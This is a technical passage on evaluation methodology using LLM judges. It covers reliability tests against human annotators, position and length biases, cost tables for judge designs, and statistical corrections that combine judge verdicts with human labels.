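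The test is unreliable when people barely agree with one another. If a judge that answers at random replaces one of the three people on a panel, only one of the three pairings still compares two people, so alpha falls to about a third of its original value. When human alpha is 0.1, that is a drop of 0.067, but the test allows a drop of 0.09, so a random judge could pass. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2, and most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs fell below that. *MultiPref*, a set of preferences between chatbot responses, was an exception at 0.28, and replacing one person with Gemini 3.1 Pro raised alpha to 0.33.

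Han and colleagues use a simpler test for judges that grade single answers against a reference. A judge's scores must first correlate at 0.80 or higher with the average human score. Its average kappa with the three human annotators must then be no more than one standard deviation below the average kappa between the humans. Of 54 models, 36 met the first requirement and 27 met both. The second requirement excludes judges that are consistently too harsh, whose scores can still correlate well with human scores. The standard deviation comes from only three pairs of humans, so the kappa threshold is imprecise.

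Four of the 27 judges agreed with people noticeably more than people agreed with each other. Han and colleagues call these judges "super-consistent". This doesn't necessarily indicate superhuman judgement or oversimplification. If three people each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time and their errors are independent, any two of them agree on 82% of items, while a perfect judge would agree with each of them on 90%.

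Passing any of these tests supports replacing one reviewer among several with the judge, but not replacing all of them with repeated calls to the same judge, because its errors would no longer average out. The tests also cannot detect a bias that the judge shares with the human reviewers.

### A task that may need experts throughout

For some tasks, the judge may be too inaccurate for escalation to save much work. Baig and colleagues found this with their safety research proposals. They built a benchmark of 92 pairs, keeping only those where a researcher was strongly confident after discussion and scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. They estimate that other experts would agree with these labels 77% of the time. Guessing would score 50%. Anthropic's Fable 5 reached 60% at its highest reasoning setting, and the other models ranged down to about 41%. Only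 Fable 5 scored higher than guessing could plausibly explain, and the margin was narrow.

The models erred partly because they gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although their instructions said not to. Removing that question from the prompt raised accuracy by 17 points in a test on only 18 pairs. Swapping the order of the proposals also shifted some models' probabilities by up to 25 points. A better prompt might therefore help, but it would have to close a large gap.

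With 50 proposals and labels from ten researchers, the benchmark is too small to rank the models precisely, but it does show that they do poorly even on pairs that experts find relatively clear. An evaluator with a task like this should have experts label every pair until an LLM judge does better than chance on a sample of the pairs. One expert per pair would not be enough, because the researchers agreed with their colleagues only 53% of the time before any filtering or discussion.

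## Dividing a budget among repeats, judges and human labels

Most evaluations need some human labels but not an expert on every pair. The evaluator then has to divide a budget among several purchases, each of which reduces a different kind of error:

- Repeated calls reduce random variation. In Yagubyan's study, it took 11 runs for the majority to match the judge's usual verdict 95% of the time.
- A second call with the order swapped cancels the direction of position bias.
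- Further judges reduce the errors they don't share, though Kohli's nine judges were worth only about two independent ones.
- More prompts reduce sampling error.
- Human labels reveal biases that all the judges share, which none of the other purchases can do.

### How much each purchase helps

Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, give a formula for judges that score responses separately. Suppose $K$ judges, drawn at random from a pool of $T$, score $m$ responses to each of $n$ prompts. The variance of a system's average score is

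$$\frac{\sigma^2_{prompt}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_{response}}{nm} + \frac{\sigma^2_{rest}}{nmK} + \frac{\sigma^2_{judge}}{K}\cdot\frac{T-K}{T-1}.$$

Adding prompts shrinks the first three terms but not the last. For Qwen 2.5 7B on the 80 MT-Bench questions, with one judge from a pool of five, the variance was 0.99, of which 0.95 came from differences between judges. Doubling the number of questions would lower the variance to 0.97, while adding a second judge would lower it to 0.39.

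Some of that judge variance comes from differences in strictness, which cancel out when the same judge scores both systems. But the gaps between systems also varied by judge. The Qwen judge gave Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen the same average score, while the Gemini and Claude judges each put Gemini ahead by 2.7 points on a ten-point scale.

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) compares ways to spend a budget, using simulated scores for 120 short texts. When the evaluator wants to rank the texts, reliability is the share of score variation that reflects real differences between them.

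| Design | Calls per text | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt wording, one model | 1 | 0.74 |
| The same, repeated five times | 5 | 0.78 |
| Four wordings, one model | 4 | 0.84 |
| One wording, three models | 3 | 0.87 |
| Two wordings, two models | 4 | 0.88 |

Kishore chose the size of each source of variation, so the table illustrates the arithmetic and isn't evidence about real judges. The simulation also gave all the models a preference for longer texts. This preference didn't show in the reliability figures, and the combined scores still correlated at 0.88 with human scores. It appeared only when Kishore checked whether the gap between model and human scores grew with length. Evaluators should therefore use human labels to look for patterns in the judge's errors, as well as to measure overall agreement.

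### The cost of judging 1,000 pairs

The table assumes that each call uses 1,500 input tokens and 200 output tokens. It uses the GPT-5.4 prices listed in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026), which are $2.50 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. For simplicity, it also assumes that all three judges cost the same.

| Design | Calls | Cost |
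|---|---|---|
| One judge, one order | 1,000 | $6.75 |
| One judge, both orders | 2,000 | $13.50 |
| Three judges taking turns, both orders | 2,000 | $13.50 |
| One judge, both orders; two more judges on the flips | 2,600 | $17.55 |
| Three judges on every pair, both orders | 6,000 | $40.50 |

In the 2,600-call design, the first judge compares every pair in both orders, which takes 2,000 calls. If its verdict flips on 15% of pairs, two more judges compare those 150 pairs in both orders, which adds 150 × 2 × 2 = 600 calls. A probe that predicts flips from one call might reduce the number of calls in the first stage, but nobody has measured the savings.

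The staged design can't detect errors on the 850 pairs where the first judge was consistent. If 15% of those verdicts are wrong, about 128 errors remain. A full panel would correct the ones where both other judges chose the better response. The first judge also decides 85% of the results alone, so the outcome is much closer to a single judge's than to a panel's. Sending a random 100 of the 850 pairs to the other two judges takes 400 more calls and shows how often they would have outvoted the first. None of the designs can reveal errors that all three judges share.

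Taking turns is a better way to use three judges when only the average matters. Each judge sees a third of the prompts, so the cost is the same as for one judge. Zhu and colleagues tested this on MT-Bench with five judges and five calls per question. They counted how often the top system differed from the one that the full set of judgements put first:

- one judge for everything: 51% of samples
- a random judge for each response: 33%
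- all five judges on one response: 27%
- five judges taking turns on five responses: 20%

The last design used five times as many responses as the third, and the budget did not include the cost of generating them. The full set of judgements was also the standard of correctness, so the test cannot detect biases that all five judges share. When judges take turns, the evaluator also cannot see which pairs they would disagree about.

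### What human labels cost

In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, 530 human labels cost $44, or about 8.3 cents each. In a comparison of equal numbers of labels, the human labels cost $316 and the LLM labels cost $4. At 8.3 cents per label, labelling 1,000 pairs once would cost $83, and labelling them three times would cost $249.

Comparing two long responses takes more work than labelling a social media post. If a specialist earns $60 an hour and needs five minutes per pair, each label costs $5. The $23 that the staged design saves over the full panel would then buy fewer than five labels. For two systems and short responses, reducing the number of calls is rarely worth the effort.

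The difference in cost matters more on a large leaderboard. Don-Yehiya and colleagues compared 22 systems on 750 prompts, which takes 173,250 comparisons per judge. At the prices above, using three judges in both orders would cost about $7,000, and the staged design would cost about $3,000.

### When repeats are good value

Lail and Markham of Composo AI used 1,753 questions from RewardBench 2 to test cheap ways to improve a judge. The judge scored four responses to each question from 1 to 10 and had to give the correct one the highest score. Costs are relative to one GPT-5.4 call per response.

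| Judge | Calls per response | Added criterion | Accuracy | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | no | 71.7% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | yes | 74.7% | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8 | no | 81.5% | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8 | yes | 83.6% | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 8 | yes | 81.5% | 1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8 | yes | 85.8% | 1.3 |

The added criterion was one sentence about what matters for the type of question, such as correct reasoning in mathematics, and it cost almost nothing. With eight calls, small models did about as well as the large one at a quarter of the price.

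Repeats probably help much less with pairwise verdicts, because a judge that must name a winner produces no tied scores to break. Lail and Markham counted every tie as an error, and averaging eight whole-number scores cut GPT-5.4's tie rate from 20.4% to 4.5%. If every tie was between the correct response and one other, breaking ties by coin toss would have raised accuracy to about 82% with one call and 84% with eight, so repeats would have added about 2 points instead of 10.

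Escalation also did poorly in this study, unlike the cascades that Jung and colleagues tested. Using variation in the small model's scores to decide how many calls to make to the large model gave 74.9% accuracy at 1.6 times the baseline cost. Eight calls to GPT-5.4 mini, without the criterion, reached 79.2% at 1.2 times the baseline cost. The variation predicted errors only weakly (AUROC 0.60), and replacing the score of one response out of four rarely changed the winner.

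*LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) gives more repeat calls to items whose scores vary more, and *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (2026) extends the idea to judges with different prices. A pair that the judge splits 60/40 needs about five times as many calls as one it splits 95/5 for an equally precise estimate of the judge's preference. Dividing repeats unevenly is useful when each item's score matters. For a win rate, using the same calls on new prompts is usually better.

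### Correcting the judge's total with human labels

A small random sample of human labels can correct the win rate from a much larger set of verdicts. The method, known as prediction-powered inference, has four steps:

1. Run the judge on all the pairs.
2. Have people label a random sample of them.
3. On that sample, subtract the human win rate from the judge's. The difference estimates the judge's error.
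4. Subtract this error from the judge's win rate on the remaining pairs, and widen the interval to allow for the uncertainty in the estimated error.

If $J$ is the judge's score on a pair and $H$ is the human score, with $n$ labelled pairs and $N$ others, the variance of the corrected win rate is

$$\frac{\text{Var}(J)}{N} + \frac{\text{Var}(J - H)}{n}.$$

Suppose there are 1,200 pairs and people label 200 of them. On the other 1,000, the judge prefers system X 58% of the time. The labelled pairs divide as follows:

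| | People prefer X | People prefer Y |
|---|---|---|
| Judge prefers X | 84 | 32 |
| Judge prefers Y | 16 | 68 |

In this sample, the judge prefers X on 58% of pairs and people prefer X on 50%, so the judge overstates X's win rate by 8 points. The corrected win rate is 58 − 8 = 50%. Without the correction, the 95% interval is 54.9% to 61.1%, which suggests a clear lead for X. The corrected interval is 42.6% to 57.4%.

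The corrected standard error is 3.8 points, but the 200 human labels alone would give 3.5. Full subtraction has made the estimate less precise, because the judge's errors vary almost as much as the human verdicts do. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, describe a standard remedy that gives the judge only partial weight:

$$\hat\theta = \bar H_n + \lambda(\bar J_N - \bar J_n), \qquad \lambda = \frac{\text{Cov}(H,J)}{(1 + n/N)\,\text{Var}(J)}.$$

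Here $\bar H_n$ and $\bar J_n$ are the human and judge win rates on the labelled pairs, and $\bar J_N$ is the judge win rate on the unlabelled pairs. In the example, $\lambda$ is 0.44 and the standard error falls to 3.1 points. Human labels alone would give the same precision with about 260 labels, so the judge's 1,200 verdicts are equivalent to about 60 extra human labels.

The labelled pairs must be a random sample of the pairs in the evaluation. When the labels come from an earlier comparison, the accuracy-based formula from Lee and colleagues is safer. It stays valid if X wins more or less often than in the labelled set, as long as the judge's accuracy on each side is unchanged, but it gives a wider interval. For the table above, its estimate is also 50%, with a standard error of 6.4 points.

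### Which pairs people should label

Sending human reviewers the pairs on which the judge flipped makes sense when each verdict matters. It is inefficient for estimating a win rate, because a flip scored as half a point can be wrong by at most half a point, while a consistent but wrong verdict is off by a full point.

Suppose a judge flips on 150 of 1,000 pairs and is wrong on 15% of the other 850, with errors equally common in both directions. An evaluator can afford 200 human labels. Labelling all 150 flips and 50 of the stable pairs gives an estimate of the human win rate on these 1,000 pairs with a standard error of 4.5 points. Labelling 37 flips and 163 stable pairs reduces the standard error to 2.6 points. In both cases, the evaluator must weight each group by its share of the 1,000 pairs.

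*Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) derives general rules for choosing which items the more expensive rater should label. The benefit of choosing items this way depends partly on how unevenly the cheaper rater's errors are spread. If errors are concentrated in an identifiable group, such as long mathematical answers, that group should get more of the labels. If they are equally common everywhere, a random sample is about as good.

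### A limit on how many labels a judge can save

Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased correction of this kind can make human labels worth more than

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

times their number, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. Unlimited judge calls cannot raise this ceiling. They then show that $\rho^2$ is at most one half when the judge is no better at judging than the system is at the task. The labels are then worth at most twice their number, so a judge can save at most half of them.

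Suppose the system answers questions and the judge marks each answer right or wrong. The theorem applies when the judge is right at least half the time, but no more often than the system. The judge then makes at least as many errors as the system, so at least half of the failures it reports are false alarms. At best, it catches every real failure and raises one false alarm for each. If the system is right 90% of the time, even this best-case judge makes each human label worth only 1.8 labels without a judge.

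The proof also assumes that every score is 0 or 1, that people label a random sample, and that the correction doesn't use the prompts' content to predict where the judge will err. A judge with half the system's error rate could raise the ceiling on savings from two to four. A judge may be this accurate when checking an answer is much easier than producing it.

The condition fits pairwise comparisons less well. There, the system's score is its win rate, which is near 50% for close competitors, and any useful judge agrees with people more often than that. The formula with $\rho$ still applies. If two systems are level and the judge errs equally often in both directions, a judge that agrees with people on a share $a$ of pairs makes each label worth at most $1/(4a(1-a))$:

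| Agreement with people | Maximum value of one label |
|---|---|
| 66% | 1.11 |
| 76% | 1.37 |
| 85% | 1.96 |
| 90% | 2.78 |

Doubling the value of the labels therefore requires about 85% agreement, but the experts in the MT-Bench study agreed with each other on only 81% of votes. The practical limit is about the same even though the theorem's condition fails. Dorner and colleagues found that GPT-4, as the judge on MT-Bench, could not double the value of the labels for any of the six systems. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, a judge could more than double it only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

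The table doesn't apply when one system is far ahead, because a judge that always chooses the stronger system often agrees with people but adds no information.

### Five thousand verdicts worth 35 labels

von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues (2026), in *The RAT*, give a practical example of a weak judge. They evaluated systems that look up documents before answering a question. They started with 200 human-labelled answers from one system, then added 5,000 answers labelled only by GPT-4o-mini. The 95% interval for the system's accuracy narrowed from 12.5 points to 11.5, and the average error of the estimate barely changed. About 35 more human labels would have narrowed the interval as much.

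The judge accepted 88% of the correct answers, but also 43% of the wrong ones. With those rates and an accuracy of about 30%, Dorner and colleagues' formula predicts an interval about 9% narrower, close to the 8% observed. An evaluator can therefore use a small pilot to estimate $\rho$ and decide whether to buy thousands of judge calls. GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model, and the task was marking single answers, so a current judge may do much better.

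### Using the judges' consensus as a starting point

DIAL, a method from Cai and colleagues, uses fewer human labels by giving up the guarantee of an unbiased result. It first fits a Bradley–Terry model with a position term for each judge and extracts the ranking the judges share. It then adjusts that ranking using human comparisons.

In the simplest version, the human labels set only one number, the scale of the gaps between systems. Fitting 20 systems from human comparisons alone requires 19 numbers. If the consensus matches human preferences, the expected error from limited data is therefore 19 times smaller in the simple version. Any mismatch remains however many labels the evaluator collects, so the simple version has the lower expected error only if the mismatch, measured as extra log loss, is below $9/n$ for $n$ human comparisons. This limit is 0.045 for 200 comparisons and 0.0045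 for 2,000.

Cai and colleagues tested DIAL with over 410,000 verdicts from 21 judges on three benchmarks. On Chatbot Arena, its rankings were close to the human ranking even with few human labels. A model fitted only to human comparisons needed 800 of them to give finite strength estimates in every test.

That result is weaker evidence for using few labels than it seems. Changing the scale cannot reorder the systems, so the simple version's ranking comes entirely from the judges. It did well because these judges' consensus was already close to the human ranking. An adaptive version lets human comparisons change the consensus. To choose how much weight to give the judges, it estimates how well each weight would predict a human comparison left out of the fit. A formula approximates this without refitting the model, so the evaluator doesn't have to set any labels aside. When Cai and colleagues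 cut the number of judge verdicts to 2,000, the adaptive version improved with more human labels, while the simple version hardly did. The adaptive version is better when the judges may share a bias, but it needs enough human labels to detect one.

### Three budgets

The right design depends on what a mistake would cost. These are reasonable starting points for comparing two systems on 1,000 prompts, using the prices above:

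| | Development check | Public ranking | High-stakes decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | one, in a random order | three taking turns, both orders | three on every pair, both orders |
| Judge calls | 1,000 | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| Human labels | about 100 when the judge or task changes | 200 random pairs for each close contest | 400 random pairs, three experts each |
| Approximate cost | $7 per run | $30 at 8.3 cents a label | $6,000 at $5 a label |

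A developer who wants to know whether a new version is better usually gains more from judging new prompts than from judging the same pairs again with the responses swapped. In the earlier example with 45 stable wins, 25 stable losses and 30 flips per 100 pairs, judging 1,000 pairs once in a random order gives a standard error of 1.5 points. Judging 500 pairs in both orders takes the same number of calls and gives a standard error of 1.8 points. Judging in both orders is better if prompts are scarce or responses are expensive to generate. A developer who makes many changes based on the judge's verdicts will also gradually fit the system to the judge's preferences, so human reviewers should recheck the results from time to time.

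For a public ranking, each judge should see the same share of prompts for every pair of systems. Otherwise a system could gain from being assigned more lenient judges. Human labels are most useful for systems that are next to each other in the ranking and whose order is uncertain. Pairs with a clear winner need fewer labels, as Han and Kim's counts of verdicts per system pair suggest, but humans should still check some of these pairs in case all the judges overrate the same system.

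A high-stakes decision should have almost as many human labels as it would take to settle the question without a judge. If people prefer X on 55% of pairs, it takes about 380 human-labelled pairs for the 95% interval to exclude 50%. A judge that agrees with people 76% of the time could reduce that number to about 280 at best.

A win rate is the wrong measure if the danger is a rare harmful response. People should instead review every response that any judge flags in either order, along with a random sample of the rest. If they find no harmful responses among 300 random unflagged ones, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the rate among unflagged responses is below 1%. A system that gives a million responses a day could still give thousands of harmful ones, so the evaluator may need a far larger sample.
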